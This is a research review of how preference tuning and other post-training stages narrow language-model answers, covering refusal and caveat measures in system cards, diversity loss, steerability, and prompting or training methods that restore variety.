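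OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests, gives no rate of needless refusals or caveats, but it does show how other measures changed. The first three rows below give the share of answers that complied with OpenAI's content rules when the prompts were deliberately difficult. HealthBench uses realistic health conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) repeated the comparison in May with updated tests and model versions, and adjusted the health scores for length.

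| Test | 5.2, March | 5.3, March | 5.2, May | 5.3, May | 5.5, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.926 | 0.866 | 0.940 | 0.857 | 0.806 |
| Self-harm | 0.923 | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.884 | 0.878 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.832 | 0.921 | 0.947 | 0.927 | 0.957 |
| HealthBench | 55.4% | 54.1% | 50.6% | 49.6% | 51.4% |

GPT-5.3 Instant scored worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on sexual content and self-harm in both comparisons. It appeared to improve on nonviolent illicit behaviour, but that gain disappeared in the May comparison, so small differences on these tests deserve little weight. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm when it tried the model with real users. ChatGPT also has separate safeguards against sexual content.

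The losses are consistent with the trade-off seen in the Arabic Qwen model, which refused fewer harmless requests but also let through more harmful ones. But the update changed many other things, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the push for fewer caveats caused the losses.

The health results for hedging are more encouraging. GPT-5.3 Instant hedged better when no further information could have settled the question (up 4.0 points), and it was better at asking for important missing information (up 4.4 points). A developer can apparently remove stock caveats and improve useful hedges at the same time. But the model got worse at seeking context before referring someone for care (down 10.1 points), which could matter more to someone with chest pain than all the removed caveats. OpenAI describes this decline as poorer emergency triage in the PDF of the card, but not in the web version.

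### Hedging as courtesy

Some hedges express tact rather than doubt. Someone who says "I think you may have been a bit hard on your sister" may be quite sure of it. Psychologists count hedging as one feature of conversational receptiveness, which is language that shows willingness to engage with another person's view. Other features include acknowledging that view, emphasising agreement and phrasing things positively. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people who write this way are more persuasive and that their disagreements escalate less.

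Isley and colleagues tested the idea on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They took replies that said yes and had models rewrite them to be more receptive without changing the verdict. Each of the 200 participants compared the original and rewritten replies to five posts, and on average they rated the rewrites of human replies 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also thought the poster would be more likely to listen to the receptive versions. The preference held even among participants who agreed that the poster was in the wrong, so it wasn't just sympathy for the poster.

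The gain was only 0.13 points for model-written replies, although rewriting increased their receptiveness about as much as it did for human replies. Human replies on the forum are often harsh or offer little more than a verdict, so they have much more room to improve. The rewrites also changed several features together, so the experiment can't show how much of either gain came from hedging.

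## Whether easy and common requests change most

The idea that tuning changes easy, common requests most rests on four steps:

1. When a request is easy, most of the answers a model produces are acceptable.
2. A judge comparing two acceptable answers therefore has to choose on manner, such as length, tone or layout.
3. Training on those choices therefore changes the manner of the answers.
4. Easy requests are common in training and in use, so the change is large and many people see it.

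No study has tested the whole argument. Each step has evidence, but it comes from different models and tasks, and connecting it takes inference. Even if every step is true, the argument shows only that answers to easy requests change in manner, not that they change more than answers to hard ones.

### Are most answers acceptable?

A base model may not answer even a plain request well. It may repeat the question, invent further questions, add background or answer incoherently, as Lin, Ravichander and colleagues explain in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023). In one test by Shypula and colleagues, a base Llama model wrote very few valid programs, even though the prompts set no goal and any program that ran and returned a result counted as valid.

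So the first step fails for SFT. When a user asks for a coffee joke, much of the change from SFT is that the model stops writing forum complaints, which has nothing to do with judges' tastes. The step is more plausible for preference tuning, because developers usually compare answers from models that already behave like assistants.

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, had judge models write a short checklist for each request and grade answers against it. The checklist for "Tell me a dad joke" asks whether the answer contains a joke, suits all ages, uses puns or other simple humour, and is concise. Any current assistant should pass nearly every time. But a joke can pass without being funny, so two acceptable answers may still differ in quality. Shypula and colleagues found that a judge model rated the stories of preference-tuned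 models 2.36 standard deviations higher than those of SFT models. The scores can't show whether the SFT stories left plenty of room for improvement or the judge was rewarding the style that preference tuning had taught.

### What judges choose on when both answers are good

Jain and colleagues published pairs of answers that had both passed their checklists as "very good" but received different scores from a reward model, Athene-RM-8B. These are five of the eight pairs:

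| Request | Higher-scoring answer | Lower-scoring answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which fish is named after Gloria Hollister? | Names the species in the words of the question (0.82) | Names the same species in other words (0.63) | 0.19 |
| Suggest one gift for a friend's 25th birthday | Personalised star map (0.53) | Cooking class (0.13) | 0.40 |
| Pick a number between 1 and 100 | 42 (0.35) | 6 (−0.25) | 0.60 |
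| How many divisors does 196 have? | Factorises 196 directly (1.07) | Starts from 14 × 14 (0.34) | 0.73 |
| Tell me a riddle | The answer is a map (0.92) | The answer is footsteps (0.07) | 0.85 |

Only the answers about the fish differ purely in style. In the other pairs, the reward model scored one number, gift, method or riddle higher than another that was just as acceptable. The second step is therefore too narrow, because when correctness doesn't settle a comparison, the choice can depend on content as well as style. Training can then remove ideas as well as change the style.

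The gaps are large enough to matter. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, judges would prefer 42 to 6 about 65% of the time with a gap of 0.60. Tuning to the optimum at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of 42 over 6 by about 400. But these pairs don't show that arbitrary preferences are strongest on easy requests, because they are selected examples and the mathematics problem has a larger gap than most of the simpler requests.

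Indirect evidence suggests that people also choose based on how something is written. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants agreed about equally often with a person's and an AI's comments on individual sentences. When asked which set of comments they preferred overall, 43.9% chose the AI's, 23.4% chose the person's, and the rest had no preference. The paper attributes the AI's lead to style and structure, which is a reasonable guess, but the study didn't vary style separately.

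Close choices are also unreliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it only slightly better. With so few comparisons, the difference between those rates could be due to chance, but 58.6% is low either way.

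If judges choose between answers at random, training doesn't push the model in any direction, because answers with equal rewards keep their starting ratio. Training changes the answers only if judges share a tie-breaker, such as a preference for longer or more familiar text. Earlier experiments found such preferences, but the preference for length varies a lot between judges, and some newer judges barely have it.

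Nor do ties occur only on easy requests. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability *p*, and the judge can always tell. Two of its answers are both right or both wrong with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If each answer independently has probability *p* of being right, the chance that two answers are both right or both wrong is 90.5% when *p* is 0.95 or 0.05, and 50% when *p* is 0.5. On a very hard problem, the judge usually has two wrong answers and may choose between them by manner, as it may with two good jokes. By this reasoning, the manner of answers should change least for requests of medium difficulty, and about equally for very easy and very hard ones. This prediction comes from a calculation rather than an experiment, and a good judge might still prefer the wrong answer with the better reasoning.

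### Where in an answer the change falls

The classic evidence that tuning mainly changes the manner of answers comes from Lin and colleagues. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 assistant, which had been through SFT and RLHF, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The tokens that ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or belonged to disclaimers and refusals.

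This only partly supports the third step. Lin and colleagues also tested two models trained with SFT but not RLHF, and mostly the same words stood out. Imitating example answers can therefore change a model's manner without any judge. Lin and colleagues also didn't report whether the shift was larger on easy requests than on hard ones.

The base and tuned models can also agree on most words even when tuning has changed the content. For example, a tuned model might write "Why did the coffee call the police? It got mugged." In place of "call", the base model might have written "taste", starting a joke about coffee that tastes like mud. But given "call", it might choose the same words as the tuned model for the rest of the joke. Nine of the ten words would then count as unchanged, although the base model would have told a different joke.

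Newer work shows that a few opening tokens can have a large effect. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) compared two base models with versions trained directly by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Their next-token probabilities differed most at the first two tokens and only slightly after that. For example, training raised from 0.14 to 0.65 the probability that Olmo 3 would open with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay".

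Opening with "Okay" affected the substance of a model's answers as well as their style. When Wang and colleagues forced a base model to open this way, its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of the version trained with reinforcement learning. The word works by association, because 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in a late part of the base model's training data open with it. The researchers then retrained the model on data in which "chicken" replaced "okay". When forced to open with "Chicken", the retrained model was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the original data.

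An opening such as "Sure! Here's a classic" might similarly lead a model to a stock joke. This is an inference, because this study applied reinforcement learning to mathematics problems and did not use preference tuning. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) has the same limitation. It found that two models trained by RLVR differed most from their base models at the start of answers to competition mathematics problems, with a smaller rise at the end. Individual answers varied widely, and large differences could appear anywhere in an answer.

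The pattern also appears outside RLVR. Lin and colleagues found that the shift shrinks as an answer goes on, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes tuning as sharply concentrating probability early in the answer. But these results combine SFT with later stages, so they don't isolate preference tuning.

Jain and colleagues isolated preference tuning in one experiment and found no loss of the variety that users would notice. They applied DPO and GRPO to an 8-billion-parameter assistant, using the Athene reward model to score answers. The number of meaningfully different answers did not collapse, and sometimes it rose. They call the experiment preliminary, and the assistant had already been through post-training, so it may have had little variety left to lose.

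### How common easy requests are

Large usage studies sort requests by topic, not by difficulty. Jain and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 10,000 random WildChat prompts, excluding very long ones, and it labelled 5,535 of them creative writing. That is a much larger share than in OpenAI's data, where writing of every kind makes up about a fifth of ChatGPT messages. The creative writing category includes two-line rhymes as well as chapters that have to fit the rest of a novel, so we can't tell from its size how many requests are easy.

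Easy requests may be less common in training than in use. Jain and colleagues tried to draw equal numbers of each kind of request from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, but had to merge two of the simplest kinds because there were too few prompts. These were questions with many correct answers, such as "Name one Spanish-speaking country", and requests for a random choice, such as rolling an imaginary die.

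How often a kind of request appears in training may not matter much, because models carry habits from one kind of prompt to another. Dierking and colleagues' models applied what they had learned to questions about work and family that were not in their training. OpenAI's reward for a playful personality made mentions of goblins more common in answers to people who had never chosen that personality. If a habit learned from long, difficult requests spreads to requests for jokes, the number of jokes in the training data won't predict how much the jokes change.

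### Four meanings of "most"

Whether easy requests change most also depends on how change is measured. The measure could be the share of diversity lost, the absolute amount lost, the shift in probabilities from the starting model, or the change a user notices. Easy requests may change most by one measure but not by another.

The first two conflict in the data from Karouzos and colleagues, who followed Olmo 3 through its training stages. The table shows the effect of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the Think models. The share is based on semantic distance, and the number of different answers is the Vendi score, out of 16.

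| Task | Base accuracy | Share of diversity kept | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56% | 36% | 2.1 → 1.4 |
| Algebra | 50% | 37% | 2.0 → 1.4 |
| Geometry | 20.5% | 54% | 2.4 → 1.7 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common errors) | 10% | 34% | 3.8 → 1.8 |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | – | 44% | 2.2 → 2.0 |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | – | 44% | 6.9 → 2.9 |

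Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss is greatest on easier tasks with one dominant solution. The results on the three mathematics tasks support this if the loss is measured as a share of the starting number of different answers. In absolute terms, GSM8K and geometry both lose 0.7 different answers, while stories lose 4.0, rising to 4.3 by the end of training, when only 2.6 remain. GSM8K could lose at most 1.1, because it starts at 2.1 and the score can't fall below 1.

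TruthfulQA doesn't fit the trend. Of the four tasks with an accuracy figure, it was the one where the base model scored lowest, yet its answers lost a slightly larger share of their diversity than those for GSM8K. Its questions are difficult because they invite common misconceptions rather than require long calculations. "Easy" in this comparison therefore means easy mathematics, and the result may not carry over to emails and jokes.

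Alpaca is the closest of these tasks to everyday requests, and its result depends heavily on the measure used. The average semantic distance between answers fell by more than half, while the number of different answers hardly changed. This can happen if the base model's answers form a few tight clusters that are far apart. For example, eight copies each of two unrelated answers have a high average distance of 0.53 but a Vendi score of only 2. Some of those clusters may have been failures to answer, in which case losing them did no harm.

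All these figures describe SFT, where no judge compares answers, so they can't support an argument about judges. The relevant stage is DPO, and its results are inconsistent. In the Instruct line, DPO raised semantic diversity on GSM8K from 0.105 to 0.141 and lowered it on geometry from 0.179 to 0.096, the opposite of what the claim predicts. In the Think line, diversity fell on GSM8K from 0.061 to 0.052 and rose on geometry from 0.107 to 0.114. RLVR later lowered the Instruct line's diversity on GSM8K to 0.078.

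The everyday tasks give the claim a little more support. In the Instruct line, DPO removed 16% of the base model's diversity on Alpaca but only 2% on the more difficult requests in WildBench. However, SFT had already left less diversity for DPO to remove on WildBench, and the two sets differ in much more than difficulty.

A larger shift in probabilities can also come with a smaller loss of diversity. If tuning changes the probabilities of two jokes from 50% each to 99% and 1%, the KL divergence from the starting model is 0.64, and nearly all the variety is lost. If the jokes start at 1% and 99% and tuning swaps those probabilities, the divergence is 4.5, about seven times as large, but the answers are as varied as before.

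Answer length also affects which requests appear to change most. Suppose the divergence is 2 at each of the first two tokens and 0.05 at every later one, which roughly approximates the pattern Wang and colleagues found. A ten-token joke would total 4.4, or 0.44 per token, while a 200-token answer would total 13.9, or 0.07 per token. The joke would have changed about six times as much per token but only a third as much overall. If easy requests do turn out to change most per token, the whole reason could be that their answers are short.

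The change a user notices depends on the task. Jain and colleagues divide requests into eight kinds and define a meaningful difference for each. For a story, it might be a different plot or setting, and for advice, a different view. Answers to a question with one correct answer should not differ meaningfully. They tested the scheme by asking 22 people to label 105 pairs of answers as the same or different. Embedding distance correlated at 0.79 with people's labels for advice but only 0.43 for questions with one correct answer, though each figure comes from just 15 pairs. Rewording a fact can evidently change the embedding without changing anything the reader cares about.

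By this standard, the loss on GSM8K would bother few users. Someone with a school math problem would be much more likely to notice that SFT in the Think line raised accuracy from 56% to 92%. Users would notice the repetition when they ask for story ideas.

Jain and colleagues also counted the meaningfully different answers in sets of five from finished assistants at a temperature of 1.0. GPT-4o averaged 1.19 for advice, 1.40 for creative writing and 2.11 for questions with one correct answer, where an average above 1 means that some answers contradicted each other. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25, 1.47 and 1.28, in the same order. The advice clearly varied little, but without base models for comparison, we can't tell from these counts how much variety tuning removed.

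### What a direct test would need

YapBench has easy prompts but no hard ones and no base models, while the Olmo studies have matched checkpoints but no everyday prompts graded by difficulty. A direct test would combine the two, with prompts in four groups:

| | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | A joke about coffee | A limerick about a rare moss |
| Hard | A wedding toast that both families will find funny | A palindrome about beekeeping |

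Researchers could measure a request's difficulty by the share of the SFT model's answers that human raters accept. They would need to count how often requests appear in both usage logs and the training data, because the two may differ. The groups they compare should have the same mix of answer lengths and of closed and open-ended requests. Otherwise, an apparent effect of difficulty could come from short answers or from requests that have few good answers.

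The models would be the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR versions from a single line of training, all with the same sampling settings. For each prompt and stage, the researchers would report:

- the share of semantic diversity lost, among all answers and among acceptable ones
- the fall in the effective number of acceptable answers
- the KL divergence from the previous stage, per token and per answer
- how often people who don't know which version wrote an answer notice a meaningful difference, both between versions and between repeated answers from one version.

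The branching factor would be a useful additional measure. It is the exponential of the average entropy per token, and it estimates how many plausible next tokens a model has at each step. For example, a two-token answer with four equally likely choices for the first token and only one for the second has a branching factor of 2. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) used it to compare base and tuned Llama models on prompts of varying complexity, so part of the method already exists.

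Comparing checkpoints would show which requests change most, but not why. To test the effect of frequency, researchers could run DPO twice from the same SFT model, replacing the common, easy prompts in one run with an equal number of other prompts. If the coffee jokes changed just as much in that run, their frequency in the preference data could not be the cause. To test the effect of ties, where judges can't separate the answers on merit, researchers would need prompts so hard that nearly every answer fails. If manner changed as much on those prompts as on the easy ones, the cause would be the ties, not the easiness of the request.

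## Whether the lost variety can be recovered by asking

An assistant that tells everyone the mugging joke may still be able to tell others if asked. Most comparisons of base and tuned models use neutral prompts, so they can't test this. Dierking and colleagues distinguish default collapse, in which a model's answers to a neutral prompt concentrate on one view, from steerability loss, in which the model gets worse at taking another view when asked to.

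An assistant that suggests beef stew to a stranger and lentil stew to someone who says they are vegan has a narrow default, but it has lost nothing, because it can still give the other answer when asked. If it kept adding butter to the vegan's lentil stew, it would have a steerability problem, because it would be failing to adapt to what the user said.

### Training a model to take one side

Dierking and colleagues looked for both problems in the models they had trained to favour one side of everyday decisions. The decisions come from CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions, each with two answers that express opposite values. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six such contrasts, and the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side of each contrast. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini,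 and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

They then tested the models on questions left out of the training. The steering prompt described one side as a principle and told the model to follow that principle regardless of what it would otherwise recommend. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the matching answer when prompted with each side, so a model that always chose the same side would score zero.

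Before training, Llama 3.1 passed this test on 88% of questions. It passed on 27% after 48 SFT updates, about 4% of the training, and on 0.9% by the end. It chose the trained side almost every time, even when told to choose the other.

DPO separated the two effects better. The trained side dominated by default at every penalty strength, but the models still passed the steering test on more than 80% of questions at the strongest penalty (β = 2), compared with fewer than 25% at β = 0.05. A model can therefore have a very strong default and keep most of its ability to take the other side, as long as the optimization isn't too strong.

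The damage was also much smaller when the models answered in their own words. A judge model rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 7 meant full agreement with the requested side and 4 was neutral. When the prompt asked for the side that training had opposed, Llama's average fell from 6.28 to 5.12 after SFT. Llama could still argue for that side, though less firmly, even though it almost never chose it when given options.

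In free text, the RLHF models with the weakest penalty were more steerable than some with a stronger one (5.38 at β = 0.001 versus 4.31 at β = 0.1), the opposite of the DPO pattern. But about a third of the answers at both settings were malformed, so neither average is very reliable.

### Can't or won't?

A model that doesn't follow an instruction may be unable to identify which answer fits it, or may be able to identify that answer and still give its usual one. To separate these cases, Dierking and colleagues showed the model the same question and principle but asked only which answer matched the principle, and told it that its own preference was irrelevant. They counted a "won't" failure if the model identified the right answers for both sides but didn't give them when steered, and a "can't" failure if it failed both tests.

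Most failures were of the second kind. The researchers then took the SFT models and trained them further on recognition questions alone, covering both sides. These are the averages for Llama 3.1:

| | Before training | After SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises the answers for both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

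(The 50% follows from the design, since one copy of the model was trained towards each side.)

The repair restored steerability and mostly left the default unchanged. But the judge accepted only 87% of the repaired models' free-text answers as valid, and only 21% of those from the copy trained to value cooperation and care over competition.

The models may still be able to recognize what the other side believes. SFT had trained them to choose one side whenever they were shown two options, and a recognition question also shows two options, so a model could fail it because of that training. This would explain why it could still argue for the other side in free text. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that the two tests have similar wording and that their repair doesn't prove that lost recognition causes lost steerability.

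Their second experiment gives another reason for caution. They trained Llama towards the majority opinions of different American groups, using questions from Pew surveys. On political questions, steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66%.

These results don't describe a deployed assistant. Dierking and colleagues rewarded the same side on every question to isolate the effect, whereas developers combine many objectives and presumably train on plenty of requests to argue a case or play a part. The multiple-choice format probably also exaggerated the loss. Each configuration had only one training run, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs.

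The preferences didn't have to be unanimous to produce a strong default. When 75% of the training labels favoured one side and RLHF used the weakest penalty, the model chose that side 93% of the time. With a 55/45 split, it did so 70% of the time. Dierking and colleagues also cite Sorensen and colleagues, who found that released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models on a broad set of tasks. Some loss of steerability probably occurs outside the laboratory, but we can't infer its size from the CDEval results.

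### Asking for several answers with probabilities

The best evidence that tuned models keep more variety than they show comes from changing the request. Zhang and colleagues, who blame typicality bias for much of the narrowing, call their method Verbalized Sampling. It works like this:

1. A standing instruction tells the model to write five responses to each request, each with a numerical probability.
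2. The instruction also tells the model to sample these at random, either from the full range of possible responses or only from unlikely ones, with probabilities below 0.10.
3. The user makes an ordinary request, such as one for a short story about a bear.
4. The user reads all five responses, or a program picks one.

The reasoning is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, and which response is typical depends on what the prompt asks for. "Tell me a joke about coffee" gets the most typical joke. A request for five jokes gets a typical list, and a request for jokes with probabilities gets a typical distribution, which should resemble the one the model learned before tuning.

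The probabilities a model states are text it writes, not a readout of its calculations, but they can be informative. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with a probability for each, and averaged the results over ten trials. The averaged probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text (KL divergence 0.12). When asked directly for a single state, models repeatedly named a few, such as California and Texas.

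On poems, stories and jokes, the method increased semantic diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over direct requests. Zhang and colleagues also tested Tülu 3 70B, whose poems had lost most of their variety by the end of DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, the DPO model kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity, compared with less than a quarter for direct requests. Human raters noticed the difference too. They scored pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

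| | Direct request | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list produced more than nine tenths of the gain. The probabilities seem to help more with poems and stories.

These averages can also make a small set of answers look large. If an assistant offered everyone the same five coffee jokes and each user picked one at random, two users would get different jokes 80% of the time. Five jokes are a big improvement on one, and enough for someone who only wants an alternative, but they are still a small set.

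Verbalized Sampling's effect on quality depends on the model and the judge. Zhang and colleagues report that it didn't reduce factual accuracy, safety or, on average, the quality of poems. But smaller models lost quality and gained less variety. In *Creative Priming* (2026), which tests a rival method, Verbalized Sampling lowered the judge's score from 90.6 to 83.2 for GPT-5-nano and from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 isn't an especially small model, so size alone doesn't explain the loss.

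### Lists and dice

Other researchers doubt that the probabilities add much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all the answers a model can give to a simple question. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities after the plain request and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Adding probabilities to the plain request lowered its coverage to 87.2%. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities added (93.8% against 92.4%), so the effect isn't consistent.

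Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, also found that plain lists often did better than Verbalized Sampling. They suggest that their results differ from earlier ones because they tuned the length of the lists and drew up to 512 answers per prompt, where earlier studies drew about 8 to 32. With so many answers, repetition between lists matters more. A model can avoid repeating a joke from earlier in the same list, but it has no access to lists it wrote in previous conversations.

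One method supplies the randomness from outside the model. The model first identifies the choices the answer requires. For a coffee joke, these might be who is speaking, what goes wrong and what form the joke takes. The model lists options for the first choice, and a random number generator picks one. The process repeats for each remaining choice, with the model taking the earlier picks into account when it lists options. Three choices with five options each give 125 possible plans, far more than the five jokes in a single list. Finally, the model drafts several complete plans, the generator picks one, and the model writes the answer.

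Geng and colleagues counted only answers that scored above 95% of the average quality of direct answers to the same prompt, so bad answers couldn't inflate the diversity. On everyday open-ended requests, Claude Opus 4.8 produced about 7.1 times as much variety by this measure as it did with direct requests, over 256 answers. When the model chose from its own lists instead of using dice, the Vendi score, a measure of diversity, fell from 10.6 to 5.3 for 128 answers, because the model tended to choose options near the middle of each list.

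These results suggest that much of the missing variety in tuned models arises because they fail to choose at random, not because they can't generate alternatives. Among Qwen 3.5 models of different sizes, those that followed instructions better also produced more variety with the dice, even though their direct answers to everyday requests tended to be less varied. The main drawback is the extra computation, since the model has to write several lists and plans before answering even a small request, such as one for a joke about coffee.

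### Turning up the temperature

A higher temperature is a poor substitute because it affects every word, including those with only one sensible option. Suppose that one word decides which joke an assistant tells, with a 99% chance of the mugging joke and a 1% chance of the decaf joke. For each of fifteen other words, the one right choice has a 99% chance, and a hundred wrong choices share the remaining 1% equally. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the chance of the decaf joke from 1% to 9%, but it reduces the chance of getting all fifteen other words right from 86% to about one in 34,000.

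In practice, software can exclude the least likely words, which reduces the damage. Geng and colleagues tried this with GPT-OSS-120B by limiting each draw to the 10 or 20 most likely tokens. At a temperature of 3, the Vendi score among acceptable answers to everyday requests rose from 2.4 to at most 3.5, compared with 10.1 for their own method. For stories, the score fell from 5.3 to 3.1 with 10 tokens and to 0.4 with 20, because few of the stories were still good enough to count.

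Yun, An and colleagues likewise found in *The Price of Format* that answers stayed similar at high temperatures. But Zhang and colleagues found that adjusting the temperature within a smaller range, 0.4 to 1.4, could still improve the balance of diversity and quality when combined with Verbalized Sampling.

### Answering without reasoning first

Olmo 3's Think models reason in writing before they answer, and this reasoning might have been steering them towards one answer. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning section, so that the models went straight to the answer. This hardly changed semantic diversity at any training stage. The largest changes were rises of 0.046 on stories and 0.025 on IFEval, which were small compared with the drops from the base model of 0.34 and 0.15 respectively.

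Quality fell most on hard tasks. Accuracy dropped by 18 points on school mathematics and by 32 on geometry, and the models' average score on difficult requests from real users fell from 4.6 to 1.4. Quality did not fall on general instructions. Answers to mathematics problems did become less logically consistent with one another, but Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to a wider range of wrong answers.

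The researchers conclude that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning without retraining. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that removing the reasoning doesn't bring the variety back. They never asked the models for several different answers, and others who have done so have recovered a good deal of variety.

### Repair by training

Users shouldn't have to write special prompts to get a different joke, and most never will, so several groups have tried to make models' default answers more varied.

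One option is more SFT, on data with the desired variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures variety by the probability of a collision, which means that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same. If *p*(*y*) is the probability of answer *y*, then

*C* = Σ *p*(*y*)²

The collision ratio *R* is the model's *C* divided by the *C* of the people it should resemble. If people tell ten coffee jokes equally often, their *C* is 0.1. A model that tells only two, equally often, has a *C* of 0.5 and an *R* of 5, so its effective number of jokes is a fifth of theirs. An *R* below 1 means the model's answers vary more than people's do.

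The paper proves that the gap between the two values of *C* can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human answers to the model's. If that divergence is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1. A model that learns the human distribution well enough must therefore also learn its variety. In the experiments, four tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters learned from people's answers to three large surveys. Three of them started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough data the ratios for all four came close to 1. On programming problems, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning moved them towards 1.

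Training a model on human answers is the most direct way to restore variety, but it requires many answers to the same kind of prompt, in realistic proportions. The model also reproduces the quality of those answers, both good and bad. That is what a survey researcher wants, but a developer who trained on a random sample of human coffee jokes would get a lot of bad ones. Filtering out the bad jokes would restore some quality, though the criteria used to filter them could narrow the range again.

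A second option is to change preference tuning so that it rewards variety as well as quality. Slocum and colleagues proposed a separate weight on variety, which lowered quality when set high. GX-Chen and colleagues rescaled the reward, with no measured loss of quality.

Other methods give the model an explicit signal for each kind of answer. Dierking and colleagues describe a method where the model first draws a token for a belief, in set proportions, and then writes an answer to match. This method needs training answers labelled with the beliefs they express, which most preference datasets don't have. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses similar tokens in reinforcement learning, and *PRISM* (2026) trains models to produce different answers on demand. With any such signal, software could choose the kind of answer at random, much as Gacha Decoding does with dice.

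Dierking and colleagues propose a third option, which lets the developer decide how often each view should appear. Let *q* be the target shares, *p* the shares in the model's answers, and *w* the weight on matching them. The new objective is

maximize E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀) − *w* KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

At the optimum, the share of each view *s* is proportional to

*p*_RLHF(*s*)^(β/(β+*w*)) × *q*(*s*)^(*w*/(β+*w*))

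where *p*_RLHF is its share under ordinary RLHF. Take the mugging and decaf jokes with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, which ordinary RLHF tells 88% and 12% of the time at β = 0.05. If the target is an even split, setting *w* to 0.05 gives 73% and 27%, and setting it to 0.45 gives 55% and 45%. An exact even split would lower the average reward only from 0.988 to 0.95. Variety is cheap when the answers are nearly as good as each other, and it costs more when the target calls for answers that score much worse.

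The formula changes only the balance between views. Within each view, the model keeps the preferences that ordinary RLHF would give it. A developer who asked for half puns and half stories could still get the same pun and the same story over and over.

The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses a judge model to rate answers on a seven-point scale between two opposing positions. It matches the target distribution across all relevant prompts together, because measuring the shares for every prompt would take too many samples. A model could therefore meet the target by always favouring planning for trips and flexibility for parties, in which case someone who repeated the question about trips would keep getting the same answer.

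So far Dierking and colleagues have tried rewarding one side of one contrast while setting a target for another in only two runs, both with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters. The KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in the first run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the second, while the rewarded side still became more dominant. The second run improved less partly because many of its questions involved both contrasts, so the reward pulled the answers away from the target. These results show that the two aims can coexist, but how often a model takes the rewarded side doesn't measure how good its answers are.

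## What the changes mean for users

Similar answers can leave every user better off and still make the whole collection of gifts, stories or emails worse. For example, a potted plant with a handwritten card is a good suggestion for a parent who asks an assistant for a Teacher's Day gift idea. But if thirty parents from the same class ask, the teacher may receive thirty potted plants. Each parent sees only one answer, so only the teacher can see the problem.

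### How everyone can gain and the group still lose

People decide whether to use an assistant by comparing its answer with what they would have come up with alone. They seldom see the answers other people get, so they have no reason to mind that the answers are similar. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, liken this to a social dilemma, in which choices that benefit each person leave the group worse off.

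Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, work out a mathematical version for writing style. In one case, a person who keeps using the same model ends up with the style

(1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × model's style

where λ is the pressure to conform. Suppose one person would rather end 80% of emails with "Cheers", another 20%, and the model does so 10% of the time. If λ is 0.5 for both, they end up at 45% and 15%, so the gap between them halves from 60 points to 30. When people choose λ for themselves, they may conform more than is best for the group, because they count the clarity and polish they gain but not the value that other people get from their distinctive style. This result assumes that other people do value it, and the paper tests the model only on synthetic data. Thejaswi and colleagues also point out that shared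 conventions can make writing clearer and reduce errors, so some conformity is welcome.

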